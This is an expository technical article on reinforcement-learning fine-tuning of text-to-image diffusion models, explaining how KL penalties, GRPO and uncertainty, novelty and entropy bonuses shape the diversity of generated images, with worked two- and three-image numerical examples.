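# Uncertainty and novelty bonuses in the reinforcement-learning fine-tuning of image generators

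## How image generators are fine-tuned on a reward, and why their images become alike

Text-to-image generators such as Stable Diffusion learn from very large collections of captioned pictures, most of them from the web. This training makes a model imitate those pictures, but it does not make the model produce images that people like or that match every detail of a prompt. Since 2023 researchers have often added a second stage of training, in which another network, the reward model, scores each generated image, and the generator's weights are adjusted to make high-scoring images more likely. Many of the methods come from reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a system learns by trying actions and receiving rewards.

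Fine-tuning on a reward raises an image generator's scores but can reduce the variety of its images. Given the same prompt twenty times, a fine-tuned model may produce pictures with nearly the same subject, pose and colours, where the pretrained model would have varied them. Researchers call this diversity collapse. One group of remedies adds to the reward an exploration bonus for images whose score is uncertain or that differ from other images. Whether such a bonus can help depends on how the training works and how the model loses variety.

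### Denoising as a chain of decisions

A denoising model learns to estimate the random noise mixed into real images during training. To generate an image, it starts from pure noise and, at each step, estimates and removes some of it. Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium, the generator in many of the experiments on this subject, takes 40 steps by default. The model takes the prompt as input at every step, and this guides the result.

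*Training Diffusion Models with Reinforcement Learning* (Black, Janner and colleagues, 2023) formulates this procedure as a sequential decision problem. The state is the prompt, the step number and the current noisy image. The action is the next, slightly cleaner image. The denoising network is the policy, since it assigns a probability to each possible next image. The reward is zero until the last step, when the reward model scores the finished image. *DPOK* (Fan, Watkins and colleagues, 2023) independently reached the same formulation.

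Reinforcement learning needs the probability of whatever the policy did, and the reformulation makes this easy to compute for each step. Each step draws from a bell curve whose centre the network predicts and whose width the sampler fixes in advance, so a formula gives the step's probability. Nobody can compute the exact probability of a finished image, because countless paths through the noise could have led to it.

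### Where the reward comes from

Four reward models recur in the experiments. The simplest, the LAION aesthetic predictor, scores an image without using the prompt. It is a linear model on top of CLIP, a network that turns images and text into comparable lists of numbers, and it was trained on 176,000 human ratings from 1 to 10. Black and colleagues note that the highest-rated images were mostly artwork. PickScore and HPSv2 (Human Preference Score, version 2) were trained on people's choices between two images for the same prompt, so their scores combine visual quality with fit to the prompt. ImageReward, which Fan and colleagues used, was trained on human assessments of images together with their prompts.

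These reward models give high scores to different kinds of pictures. Clark, Vicol and colleagues (2023), in *Directly Fine-Tuning Diffusion Models on Differentiable Rewards*, fine-tuned one generator on the aesthetic predictor, PickScore and HPSv2 in turn, with the same 45 animal names as prompts, and got visibly different styles. HPSv2 tended to produce more colourful and less photographic images. A high alignment score therefore reflects the scoring of one particular network and does not establish that people in general prefer the picture.

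### Three ways to train on it

The easiest way to use a reward model is to generate many images and keep those it scores highest, which requires no training. In *Understanding Reinforcement Learning-Based Fine-Tuning of Diffusion Models*, Uehara, Zhao and colleagues (2024) point out that this works well only if the pretrained model already makes good images fairly often. Fine-tuning changes the model's weights, so images that were rare can become common.

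The method of Black and colleagues, denoising diffusion policy optimisation (DDPO), is a policy gradient. The current model generates a batch of images, the reward model scores them, and the update makes each denoising step more probable in proportion to the score of the image it led to:

$$\nabla_\theta J=\mathbb{E}\left[r(x_0,c)\sum_{t=1}^{T}\nabla_\theta\log p_\theta(x_{t-1}\mid x_t,c)\right]$$

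Here $c$ is the prompt, $x_T$ the starting noise, $x_0$ the finished image and $\theta$ the weights. The gradient uses only the reward's numerical value, so the reward can come from any source. Black and colleagues, for example, used the size of the compressed image file as a reward. DPOK uses the same kind of gradient and adds a penalty for moving away from the pretrained model.

Group relative policy optimisation (GRPO) changes what counts as a good score. For each prompt the model makes a group of $G$ images, and each image receives an advantage, its reward measured against the rest of the group:

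$$A_i=\frac{r_i-\mathrm{mean}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}{\mathrm{std}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}$$

Fine-tuning makes an image with a positive advantage more probable and one with a negative advantage less probable. For example, suppose the pretrained model makes only two images for a prompt. Image A has probability 0.9 and a reward of 0.6, while image B has probability 0.1 and a reward of 0.5. A typical group of ten holds nine copies of A and one of B. The mean reward is 0.59 and the standard deviation is 0.03, so each A has an advantage of +0.33 and B has an advantage of −3. The update therefore pushes B's probability down strongly, even though B is a good picture with a reward only slightly below A's. The advantages would be the same if the rewards differed by 0.001 instead of 0.1, because dividing by the standard deviation removes the scale of the difference.

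*Flow-GRPO* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) applied GRPO to flow models, the type of denoising model behind most recent image generators. A flow model normally turns the same starting noise into the same picture every time, which leaves reinforcement learning little to explore. Liu and colleagues replaced the deterministic steps with random ones that keep the overall distribution of images the same at every noise level. They also cut the number of steps from 40 to 10 during training, since rough images were good enough to learn from, and used all 40 afterwards.

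A third approach replaces trial and error with direct calculation. Because the reward models are neural networks, the trainer can calculate how the score would change if each pixel changed, and carry this gradient back through the denoising steps to the generator's weights. Clark and colleagues' version, DRaFT, raised the aesthetic score more than 200 times faster than DDPO. The gradient could explode when carried through all 50 steps of their sampler, and using the last step alone gave the most improvement for the computing time. The method needs a reward with a usable gradient, which rules out a live human rater. In these runs, the images first improved and then converged on very similar high-scoring pictures.

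### What the objective asks for

Suppose an image generator is trained only to maximise average reward, with an exact optimiser, unlimited computing time and a network able to represent any distribution. It would learn to make the single highest-scoring image every time, because any other image would lower the average. *Elucidating Optimal Reward-Diversity Tradeoffs in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (Jena, Taghibakhshi and colleagues, 2024) proves this and argues that this collapse into one image would happen with any reward model, however good. The paper thereby disputes the earlier view of Clark and colleagues, who took the collapse as a sign of defects in the reward models.

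Their mathematics is right, but the proof requires one image to score higher than all the others. If a thousand images tied for the top score, any mixture of them would be optimal, but exact ties are unlikely because trained reward models output continuous numbers. Both papers call the loss of variety "reward hacking", which confuses it with the exploitation of errors in the reward. B disappears even when A and B have exactly the scores they deserve and training has no error to exploit.

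The usual safeguard is the KL penalty. Write $q$ for the fine-tuned model's distribution over images for some prompt, and $p_{\text{pre}}$ for the pretrained model's. The objective becomes

$$\max_q\ \mathbb{E}_{x\sim q}[r(x)]-\beta\,\mathbb{E}_{x\sim q}\left[\log\frac{q(x)}{p_{\text{pre}}(x)}\right]$$

where the second expectation is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how far $q$ has moved from $p_{\text{pre}}$. The exact solution takes a few lines, which *On-Policy Self-Distillation with Sampled Demonstrations Reduces Output Diversity* (2026) sets out for the general case. Add a multiplier $\lambda$ to keep the probabilities summing to one, differentiate with respect to $q(x)$ and set the result to zero:

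$$r(x)-\beta\left(\log\frac{q(x)}{p_{\text{pre}}(x)}+1\right)+\lambda=0$$

Solving for $\log q(x)$ gives $\log p_{\text{pre}}(x)+r(x)/\beta$ plus a constant, and so

$$p^*(x)\propto p_{\text{pre}}(x)\,\exp\!\left(\frac{r(x)}{\beta}\right)$$

The optimal policy keeps the pretrained model's probabilities and multiplies each by a factor that grows exponentially with the reward.

Nobody can compute the divergence between two distributions of finished images in practice, so DPOK instead penalizes the sum of the divergences at each denoising step. Fan and colleagues show that this sum is always at least as large as the divergence it replaces. Uehara and colleagues prove that the problem with the step-by-step penalty still has the same solution $p^*$, assuming that training can also adjust the distribution of the starting noise. DPOK keeps that distribution fixed, so its solution is only approximately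 $p^*$. The approximation is good when the finished image depends little on the starting noise.

For two images, the formula gives the odds after fine-tuning as the pretrained odds multiplied by $\exp(\text{reward gap}/\beta)$. *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse* (GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues, 2025) uses this relation as its main tool. The pretrained odds of A against B are 9 to 1, and the reward gap is 0.1. With $\beta=0.1$, the odds become $9e$, about 24.5 to 1, and B's share falls from 10% to about 3.9%. The average reward rises from 0.590 to 0.596.

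| β | B's share of images at the optimum |
|---|---|
| no fine-tuning | 10% |
| 1 | 9.1% |
| 0.1 | 3.9% |
| 0.05 | 1.5% |
| 0.02 | 0.07% |
| 0.01 | 0.0005% |

As $\beta$ goes to zero, all the probability moves to A. The same happens with any number of images, as long as a single image has the top score. GX-Chen and colleagues calculate that when two otherwise equally likely outputs differ in reward by 0.1 and $\beta=0.001$, a value they describe as common, the better output becomes $2.6\times10^{43}$ times more probable than the other. They tested language and chemical models, but the algebra is the same for any kind of output.

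Even if the rare image B scored 0.6 like A, the exponential factors would cancel and B would stay at 10% for any value of $\beta$. To become as likely as A at $\beta=0.1$, B would need a reward of about 0.82.

Under the same formula, every output that the reference model can produce keeps a probability above zero, but that probability can be very small. At $\beta=0.01$, B appears about once in 200,000 images. *Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) argues that a KL penalty prevents mode collapse because these probabilities stay above zero, but that doesn't ensure that outputs like B appear often enough to keep the images varied.

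A larger $\beta$ preserves more variety but lowers reward. Jena and colleagues found it laborious to choose a good value when they added the penalty to DRaFT. Stable Diffusion XL gave high-quality images at a weight of 10, while the older Stable Diffusion 1.4 broke down there and did best at 0.1, and each setting they tried took 32 GPU-hours. They also object to penalizing all denoising steps equally. Early steps determine what kind of picture will emerge and late steps fill in detail, so a uniform penalty restricts changes to detail as much as changes to composition. GRPO divides rewards by their spread within the group, which has roughly the same effect as multiplying $\beta$ by that spread. In the group of nine As and one B, a nominal $\beta$ of 0.1 acts like 0.003.

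However, when Liu and colleagues trained Flow-GRPO on PickScore without the penalty, visual diversity collapsed, although their image-quality measures did not drop. With a suitably weighted penalty, they could reach the same high reward and keep image quality, but training took longer.

### What training on the model's own images adds

The collapse described so far comes from the objective, so even a perfect optimiser would produce it. Real training can make it worse, because in policy-gradient methods and GRPO the model learns only from images it has just made. In *Beyond the Dirac Delta*, Liu, Li and colleagues (2026) split the gradient into a term that increases reward and a term that pulls the model back towards its pretrained version, and observe that both are averages over the current model's own output. Once the model stops making some kind of image, the second term can no longer pull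 it back towards making that kind.

In the two-image example, suppose that random fluctuation in a run with $\beta=0.1$ reduces B to 1%, below its optimal 3.9%. The KL penalty should bring it back up, but with groups of 16 images, 85% of groups now contain no B. Every image in such a group is an A, so every advantage is zero and the group provides no information about B. When B was at 10%, only 19% of groups contained no B.

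Sinha, Elango and Liu (2026), in *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning*, describe a related feedback effect that occurs even with perfect sampling. They study a simplified learner that chooses directly among outcomes and follows the exact gradient of average reward, with no KL term. The logarithm of the odds between outcomes $i$ and $j$ changes at the rate $p_i a_i-p_j a_j$, where $p$ is an outcome's current probability and $a$ is its reward minus the current average, so each outcome's update is scaled by its own probability. Suppose the model makes two equally good images and also something worse. The two good images have the same positive advantage, but the more common one gets the larger update, which shifts the odds further in its favor.

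For A and B, the rate is $0.2\,q(1-q)$, where $q$ is B's share. It is 0.018 when B has 10% and 0.002 when B has 1%, so the decline slows as B gets rarer. Recovery slows just as much. If new ratings put B's reward 0.1 above A's, B's share would grow about nine times more slowly from 1% than from 10%. Sinha and colleagues tested their analysis on grid worlds, language models and molecule generators, not on images. A denoising network that shares its weights among all pictures will not follow these equations exactly.

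### Measuring variety, and what exploration has to do with it

*Multi-Axis Max@K Reinforcement Learning for Representative Diversity in Text-to-Image Generation* (Onoda, Parmas and colleagues, 2026) stresses that diversity is a property of a set of images, not of a single image. The common measures all take a set as input. The most direct is the mean distance between pairs of images made for the same prompt. The distance may come from DreamSim, a network tuned to human judgements of similarity, or from LPIPS, which compares the internal responses of an image-recognition network and depends more on texture and layout. The Vendi score estimates how many distinct images a set effectively contains. It is 1 if all the images are identical and equals the size of the set if none resemble each other. Recall is the share of the pretrained model's images that have a near match among the fine-tuned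 model's, so the pretrained model scores 1 by construction.

These measures can give conflicting results. If A and B look nothing alike, the fall in B's share from 10% to 3.9% cuts the mean pairwise distance by more than half and lowers the Vendi score from 1.38 to 1.18. Recall stays the same as long as the sample is large enough to contain one B.

Exploration concerns which images are generated during training and whether better ones turn up among them, while diversity concerns how varied the finished model's images are. Flow-GRPO uses random steps to explore, and Liu and colleagues found that reducing the randomness made training much less efficient. Even with these random steps, the model lost its visual diversity when they dropped the KL penalty. With a very strong penalty, the model keeps its variety but discovers almost nothing.

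An exploration bonus can help training find high-reward images without making the output more varied. The rewards of A and B are both known, so a bonus for uncertainty would be zero even as B became rarer. Now add an image C, which has a reward of 0.9 but which the pretrained model makes only once in ten thousand attempts. Ordinary training may never come across C, and an exploration bonus can lead training to it. But at $\beta=0.02$ the optimal policy then makes C more than 99% of the time, so the images are as alike as before.

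## What a bonus makes the model optimise

An exploration bonus changes the reward, and with it the distribution of images that is optimal. Let $u(x)$ be the bonus for image $x$, such as its reward uncertainty, and let $\lambda$ be the weight that the trainer gives it. With the KL penalty, the objective becomes

$$\max_q\ \mathbb{E}_{x\sim q}[r(x)+\lambda u(x)]-\beta\,\mathbb{E}_{x\sim q}\left[\log\frac{q(x)}{p_{\text{pre}}(x)}\right]$$

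The derivation of the plain KL optimum works for any reward that depends only on the image and the prompt. The sum $r+\lambda u$ can therefore take the place of $r$ in the solution:

$$p^*(x)\propto p_{\text{pre}}(x)\,\exp\!\left(\frac{r(x)+\lambda u(x)}{\beta}\right)$$

*Feedback Efficient Online Fine-Tuning of Diffusion Models* (Uehara, Zhao and colleagues, 2024) proves a version of this formula for its method, SEIKO, which trains in several rounds and uses an uncertainty estimate as the bonus. The formula does not cover bonuses that compare an image with others in its batch, because the value of such a bonus changes as the model changes.

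*DreOPD* (2026), a paper on flow models, proves that this optimum is unique, because the objective equals a constant minus $\beta$ times the KL divergence between $q$ and $p^*$. Any training step that raises the objective therefore brings the model closer to $p^*$. The trainer sets this target distribution through the choice of $u$ and $\lambda$.

### How much bonus offsets a lower reward

He, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *GARDO*, apply the odds relation from the previous section to image generators. A bonus adds one term to it:

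$$\frac{p^*(A)}{p^*(B)}=\frac{p_{\text{pre}}(A)}{p_{\text{pre}}(B)}\,\exp\!\left(\frac{r(A)-r(B)-\lambda\,[u(B)-u(A)]}{\beta}\right)$$

The odds of B against A are the same as in the pretrained model when $\lambda[u(B)-u(A)]$ equals the reward gap $r(A)-r(B)$, for any $\beta$. To make B as common as A, $\lambda[u(B)-u(A)]$ must exceed the reward gap by $\beta\log[p_{\text{pre}}(A)/p_{\text{pre}}(B)]$, which offsets B's rarity in the pretrained model.

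In the two-image example, suppose the rewards of 0.6 for A and 0.5 for B are now estimates, and B's estimate is based on fewer ratings. Let $u(A)=0.1$ and $u(B)=0.5$, and keep $\beta=0.1$.

| λ | B's share at the optimum | Mean reward | Vendi score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.9% | 0.596 | 1.18 |
| 0.25 | 10% | 0.590 | 1.38 |
| 0.5 | 23% | 0.577 | 1.72 |
| 0.8 | 50% | 0.550 | 2.00 |
| 1 | 69% | 0.531 | 1.86 |
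| 2 | 99% | 0.501 | 1.05 |

At $\lambda=0.25$ the bonus cancels the reward gap, so the optimal policy is the pretrained model. At $\lambda=1$ the mean reward is 0.531, below the pretrained model's 0.590. The Vendi score, computed here by treating A and B as completely dissimilar, peaks when the two images are equally frequent, then falls as B replaces A.

A bonus changes the optimal policy only if some images receive a larger bonus than others, and a method can fail to meet this condition by accident. Li, Oh and Li (2025), in *General Exploratory Bonus for Optimistic Exploration in RLHF*, found a case in the fine-tuning of language models. Several methods add a term to the reward model's training that favours scores under which the best policy would receive a higher reward. Their designers hoped to raise the scores of untried responses. But human comparisons determine only the differences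 between scores, so the reward model can satisfy the extra term by raising every score equally. Li and colleagues prove that, under the usual KL penalty, these methods lead to the same policies as training without the bonus.

### Bonuses that fade and bonuses that stay

The effect on the final model depends on how $u$ changes during training. When SEIKO uses a linear reward model, an image's bonus shrinks as people rate images with similar features. In the simplest case, where each image has its own feature, the bonus is $c/\sqrt{n+1}$, where $n$ is the number of ratings the image has received and $c$ is a constant. With $c=0.5$, A in the example would have 24 ratings and a bonus of 0.1, and B would have no ratings and a bonus of 0.5.

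Suppose people now rate B and confirm its score of 0.5, while A stays at 24 ratings. With $\lambda=1$, B's share at the optimum falls from 69% to 34% after one rating, 15% after three and 7% after eight. After 24 ratings both bonuses are 0.1 and cancel, so B's share returns to 3.9%, the same as without a bonus.

The path can still determine whether training finds the best image. Take image C from the previous section, which the pretrained model makes once in ten thousand attempts. Nobody has rated it, and the reward model predicts a score of 0.5, while people would give it 0.9. Without a bonus, the optimal policy at $\beta=0.1$ makes C about once in 25,000 images. If the bonus is by now 0.1 for A and B and 0.5 for C, the policy makes C about once in 470 images, so raters soon see it. Once they have scored C at 0.9 and its bonus has shrunk to 0.1, the optimal policy at $\beta=0.1$ still makes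 it once in 470, because the extra bonus happened to equal the error in the prediction. At $\beta=0.02$ the policy makes C almost every time, as before. If the ratings had confirmed the predicted 0.5, C would have gone back to once in 25,000 at $\beta=0.1$.

A bonus fades only if it rewards reducing uncertainty that more data can remove. In *On Efficient Bayesian Exploration in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Caron, Hicks and Mavroudis (2025) prove that bonuses for information gain, the amount by which a new observation reduces the learner's uncertainty, converge to zero as the learner becomes sure of its environment. A bonus for prediction error may never fade, because some outcomes stay random however much data the learner has, and Caron and colleagues warn that a persistent bonus can bias the final policy. The same problem would arise with images if the bonus rewarded the spread of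 people's ratings. When people disagree about a picture, more ratings give a better estimate of its average score but don't remove the disagreement, so the bonus would never disappear.

*When Do Intrinsic Rewards Lead to Exploration?* (Viteri, Gomezjurado Gonzalez and Barrett, 2026) analyses an extreme case of attraction to randomness. An agent faces a machine whose alarm may ring one day. At the start it can either inspect the machine to learn whether the alarm will ever ring, or keep a display of random digits and colours switched on. The agent already knows the probabilities behind the display, so it learns nothing by watching. With a bonus for surprising observations, every optimal policy skips the inspection and watches the display. A bonus for rarely seen observations has the same result whenever the agent adds up its rewards over 64 steps or more, even though the bonus for each observation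 shrinks every time it recurs. The proofs concern exact optima in a toy environment, but random texture in an image, like the display, is different every time and offers nothing to learn.

Even a bonus that fades can dominate training for a long time first. *Position* (2024), a paper on benchmarking in reinforcement learning, includes an experiment in which an agent navigating four rooms with the largest bonus practically ignored the task reward until the bonus had decayed. *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) cautions that novelty bonuses can change the optimal policy even though they usually shrink with familiarity. Likewise, if a fine-tuning run ends while the bonuses are still unequal, the saved model keeps their effect. A trainer can avoid this by reducing $\lambda$ to zero before the run ends.

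Potential-based reward shaping is another way to keep a bonus from changing which outcome is best. At each step, the learner receives a bonus equal to the change in a quantity called the potential. Without discounting, these bonuses add up over a whole run to the final potential minus the initial one. If every possible end point has the same potential, the total cannot favour any outcome. Liu and colleagues' *Beyond the Dirac Delta* uses a measure of how much an image differs from the rest of its group as the potential, and states a theorem that the optimal policy does not change. In its method, however, the sum still includes the potential of the finished image, which varies between images. For finished images, the shaping is therefore equivalent to an ordinary bonus that does not fade. Suppose that A ends with a potential of 0.1 and B with 0.5, and that the weight is 1. The totals are then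 0.7 for A and 1.0 for B, so B replaces A as the best image.

### Why a fixed bonus does not create diversity

With a fixed bonus, the model still collapses onto the image with the highest $r+\lambda u$ as $\beta$ goes to zero. In the example, that image is A when $\lambda$ is below 0.25 and B when it is above. At $\lambda=1$, B has 69% of the probability at $\beta=0.1$, 98% at $\beta=0.05$ and more than 99.999% at $\beta=0.02$. The images are then as alike as they would be without a bonus, and their $r$ is lower. At exactly $\lambda=0.25$, the two images tie and B stays at 10% for every $\beta$, but this requires tuning $\lambda$ to this pair.

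The bonus increased variety at $\beta=0.1$ because the uncertain image happened to be the rare one. If A had a bonus of 0.5 and B a bonus of 0.1, $\lambda=1$ would reduce B's share to less than 0.1%. In a real generator, uncertain images are often rare, because raters mostly see the kinds of images the model makes often. But a model can also make many images of a kind that its reward model has never learned to score.

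A per-image bonus can maintain variety at every $\beta$ if the trainer designs it for that purpose. GX-Chen and colleagues propose a method called Mode Anchored Reward Augmentation, which first sets a threshold for a good reward. Among the outputs above the threshold, it picks as an anchor $z$ the one that is most probable under the pretrained model. Every good output $x$ then gets the reward

$$\bar r(x)=r(z)+\beta\log\frac{p_{\text{pre}}(z)}{p_{\text{pre}}(x)}$$

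If both A and B count as good, A is the anchor and B's reward rises from 0.5 to 0.82 at $\beta=0.1$. The optimal policy then generates each image half the time. The added reward depends on $\beta$, so the shares stay equal when $\beta$ shrinks. GX-Chen and colleagues report more diversity without a loss of quality in language and chemical models, whose output probabilities are easy to compute. The method would need to approximate $p_{\text{pre}}(x)$ for a denoising model. It also ignores uncertainty and differences in reward above the threshold.

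### Paying for entropy

Many reinforcement-learning methods encourage variety with an entropy bonus. The entropy of a distribution, $H(q)=-\mathbb{E}_{x\sim q}[\log q(x)]$, is highest when the probability is spread evenly. Adding $\lambda H(q)$ to the KL-penalised objective and differentiating as for the plain optimum, with $\mu$ now the multiplier, gives

$$r(x)-\beta\left(\log\frac{q(x)}{p_{\text{pre}}(x)}+1\right)-\lambda\,(\log q(x)+1)+\mu=0$$

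Collecting the terms in $\log q(x)$ and dividing by $\beta+\lambda$ leads to

$$p^*(x)\propto p_{\text{pre}}(x)^{\beta/(\beta+\lambda)}\,\exp\!\left(\frac{r(x)}{\beta+\lambda}\right)$$

An identity in *Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* explains the two exponents. The KL penalty is the sum of an entropy bonus of weight $\beta$ and a term of the same weight that favours images likely under the pretrained model. The extra bonus raises the weight on entropy to $\beta+\lambda$ but leaves the weight on the second term at $\beta$. The pretrained model's preferences and the rewards therefore both count for less relative to entropy.

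With $\beta=\lambda=0.1$, the pretrained odds of 9 to 1 shrink to their square root, 3 to 1, and the reward gap multiplies them by $e^{0.5}\approx1.65$ instead of $e$. The final odds are 4.9 to 1, so B gets about 17% and the mean reward is 0.583. An uncertainty bonus with $\lambda=0.4$ gives B the same share.

A third image shows how the two bonuses differ. Let D be a garbled picture with a reward of 0.1. Raters have scored it often, so its uncertainty is 0.1, the same as A's. The pretrained model makes D 1% of the time, B 10% and A the remaining 89%. The optimal shares at $\beta=0.1$ are as follows.

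| Objective | A | B | D |
|---|---|---|---|
| KL penalty only | 96.0% | 4.0% | 0.007% |
| with uncertainty bonus, λ = 0.4 | 83.0% | 17.0% | 0.006% |
| with entropy bonus, λ = 0.1 | 82.5% | 16.8% | 0.7% |

The uncertainty bonus favours only B. The entropy bonus also makes D about a hundred times more common, even though everyone who rated D agrees that it is bad. In effect, the entropy bonus adds $-\lambda\log q(x)$ to each image's reward. This term depends only on how rarely the current model makes the image, so it flattens the whole distribution, including the parts that fine-tuning was supposed to suppress.

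The entropy bonus for an image shrinks as the image becomes more common, so it works against collapse directly. If $\beta$ goes to zero while the entropy weight $\lambda$ stays at 0.1, the optimum approaches a distribution proportional to $\exp(r/\lambda)$, and B ends up with 27% in the original two-image example. The weight has to be substantial, because GX-Chen and colleagues show that a small one used without a KL penalty lets tiny reward gaps produce the same extreme odds as a small $\beta$. The uncertainty bonus for B shrinks only when someone rates B, however often the model makes it.

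Sinha and colleagues instead divide each outcome's reward by its current probability. Without a KL penalty, each outcome's probability then becomes proportional to its original reward, which would give B 45%. A KL penalty still keeps the model near its pretrained version, but it is no longer needed to prevent collapse.

### Why the KL penalty matters more with a bonus

Suppose the trainer defines novelty as rarity under the pretrained model and sets $u(x)=-\log p_{\text{pre}}(x)$. Substituting this into the optimum with a per-image bonus gives

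$$p^*(x)\propto p_{\text{pre}}(x)^{1-\lambda/\beta}\,\exp\!\left(\frac{r(x)}{\beta}\right)$$

*Temper and Tilt Lead to SLOP* (Wang, Liu and Koike-Akino, 2026) studies distributions of this form as a way to choose among a model's outputs without retraining it. When $\lambda=\beta$, the exponent is zero and the pretrained model drops out of the formula. When $\lambda>\beta$, the exponent is negative, and an image becomes more probable the less likely it was under the pretrained model. The entropy bonus cannot cause this reversal, because its exponent $\beta/(\beta+\lambda)$ is never negative.

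With $\beta=0.1$, B gets 27% at $\lambda=0.1$ and 77% at $\lambda=0.2$. This change looks harmless for A and B, but it would be disastrous over all possible images. A 512 by 512 pixel colour image consists of 786,432 numbers, and almost every combination of values looks like static. Once the pretrained model no longer favours recognisable pictures, only the reward model can steer fine-tuning away from static, and its training data included few such images.

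Other measures of novelty or uncertainty have the same problem. Static is unlike every earlier picture, and a sound uncertainty estimate should be high for it because nobody has rated anything similar. Without a KL penalty, the optimal policy makes only the image with the highest $r+\lambda u$, which may well be noise. Generators can drift towards noise even without a bonus. When He and colleagues trained one on a reward for legible text, it produced noisy images with blurred backgrounds while the reward rose. Liu and colleagues observe that noisy, low-quality images can also earn exaggerated diversity rewards, so a diversity bonus can add to this drift.

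Uehara and colleagues require a positive weight on the penalty that keeps SEIKO close to the pretrained model. They set the true reward to zero for anything the pretrained model cannot produce, such as an unnatural image or an impossible molecule. Their uncertainty estimate only has to be valid for images that the pretrained model can produce. Outside that set, the learned reward and its bonus could both be wrong, and asking a rater about an image would waste a query.

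The KL penalty limits how much a bonus can change the model's outputs. If $u$ lies between 0 and 1, the bonus can change the odds between two images by a factor of at most $e^{\lambda/\beta}$. With $\lambda=1$, this limit is about 22,000 at $\beta=0.1$ and $5\times10^{21}$ at $\beta=0.02$, so lowering $\beta$ to get more reward also lets the bonus change the odds far more.

If the pretrained model gives an image zero probability, the fine-tuned model does too, because the formula multiplies that probability by a finite number. A KL-penalised bonus can therefore only re-weight what the pretrained model can already make. In practice, the random steps of a denoising model give almost any image some tiny probability, but offsetting a very low probability takes a large bonus. If the pretrained model makes an image once in $10^{40}$ attempts, cancelling that factor at $\beta=0.1$ would take a bonus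 of about 9, while the rewards in the example are below 1.

He et al. object that a fixed penalty keeps the model from discovering images that its pretrained version does not produce, so they periodically replace the pretrained model in the penalty with a recent copy of the fine-tuned one. *Diffusion Reinforcement Learning via Centered Reward Distillation* (2026) points out that such updates accumulate, because each round multiplies the probabilities by another exponential factor. If every round reached its optimum, $K$ rounds would have the same effect as dividing $\beta$ by $K$. With a fixed bonus at $\lambda=1$ and $\beta=0.1$, B's probability would rise from 69% after the first round to 98% after the second, but an image that started with zero probability would still have zero probability.

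## Uncertainty bonuses when new ratings can be obtained

The bonuses for images A, B and C in the examples so far were assumed. In a real run, the trainer has to calculate the bonus for an unrated image from the ratings of other images. A high bonus means that the image may be better than its predicted score. If people or an expensive evaluator can rate new images during training, the trainer can check this with a reward query.

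### Gaps among the rated images

One estimate treats the reward as a weighted sum of features. Let $\phi(x)$ be a list of $d$ numbers that describes image $x$. Uehara and colleagues, whose method SEIKO can use this estimate, recommend taking the numbers from the last layer of the reward network. For rated images $x_1,\dots,x_n$, the bonus is

$$u(x)=C\min\!\left(1,\sqrt{\phi(x)^\top(\Sigma+\lambda_0 I)^{-1}\phi(x)}\right),\qquad \Sigma=\sum_{j=1}^{n}\phi(x_j)\phi(x_j)^\top$$

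Here $I$ is the identity matrix and $C$ sets the size of the bonus. The small positive constant $\lambda_0$, which is separate from the bonus weight $\lambda$, keeps the inverse defined when there are few ratings. Each rating makes $\Sigma$ larger in the direction of the rated image's features, so the square root is small for images that resemble many rated ones.

Suppose the first of two features measures how much an image looks like a photograph, and the second how much it looks like a painting. People have rated 24 photographs, each with features (1, 0), and no other images. With $\lambda_0=1$, the matrix $\Sigma+\lambda_0 I$ has 25 and 1 on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere. With $C=0.5$, a photograph gets a bonus of $0.5\sqrt{1/25}=0.1$ and a painting gets 0.5, the same as A and B earlier. People then rate a photorealistic painting three times.

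| Image | Features | Bonus before | Bonus after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Photograph | (1, 0) | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| Painting | (0, 1) | 0.50 | 0.30 |
| Photorealistic painting | (0.6, 0.8) | 0.40 | 0.23 |

The bonus for ordinary paintings falls from 0.50 to 0.30, although nobody has rated one, because the estimate also uses ratings of similar images. The estimate is therefore usable for a generator that never makes exactly the same picture twice.

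The bonus depends only on the images' features, not on the scores people gave them. The bonus for photographs would be 0.1 whether all 24 ratings were 0.6 or half were 0.2 and half were 1.0. Unlike a bonus for the spread of the ratings, it therefore shrinks with more ratings even when people disagree. If two images have the same features, rating one also shrinks the bonus for the other, even if people would judge them differently. An image whose features are all close to zero gets almost no bonus, however strange it looks.

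### Disagreement between reward models

SEIKO's other uncertainty estimate comes from a bootstrap ensemble. The trainer draws $n$ ratings at random with replacement from the $n$ available, which leaves out about 37% of them, and trains a reward model on the sample. Repeating this gives several reward models. They make similar predictions for images like those people have rated often, but their predictions for unfamiliar images depend more on which ratings each model was trained on.

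For images, Uehara and colleagues use the highest prediction from four models as the reward, so there is no separate bonus term. Suppose the models give a familiar image aesthetic scores of 5.9, 6.0, 6.1 and 6.2, and an unfamiliar image 4.5, 5.5, 6.0 and 7.0. The familiar image has the higher mean, 6.05 against 5.75, but the unfamiliar one gets the higher reward, 7.0 against 6.2. The implied bonus is the reward minus the mean, which is 0.15 for the familiar image and 1.25 for the unfamiliar one. If the predictions follow a bell curve, the highest of four is on average about one standard deviation above the mean.

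The ensemble's uncertainty estimate depends on the scores as well as the features. Contradictory ratings can make its members disagree, at least while there are few ratings. But four networks with the same architecture and input features can all make the same mistake, in which case the estimate is too low. Taking the maximum of their predictions also lets one erratic model make an image look good. Other methods treat such disagreement as a warning and subtract it from the reward.

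### Novelty as prediction error

A third kind of estimate ignores the reward altogether. *Exploration by Random Network Distillation* (2018) uses two neural networks. The first, the target, has random weights that never change, and turns each observation into a list of numbers. The second, the predictor, learns to reproduce the target's output on the observations collected so far. Its squared error is the novelty bonus:

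$$u(x)=\lVert \hat f(x)-f(x)\rVert^2$$

The predictor has been trained on familiar observations but not on new ones, so its error should be larger on new ones. The paper tests this on handwritten digits by training the predictor on a mixture of zeros and one other digit, with the total number of examples held constant, and measuring the error on unseen examples of the other digit. The error falls as that digit's share of the training set grows. However, a sufficiently powerful predictor could in principle match the target exactly on every input, and the bonus would then vanish everywhere, even for images unlike any in the training set.

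If the predictor trains on every generated image, the bonus measures how different an image is from earlier output. If it trains only on rated images, the bonus is closer to reward uncertainty, but it still counts differences that don't affect the score, such as a new background colour when raters don't care about backgrounds. The target always gives the same output for the same image, so the predictor has no random outcomes to predict, but random texture in the images can still keep its error high.

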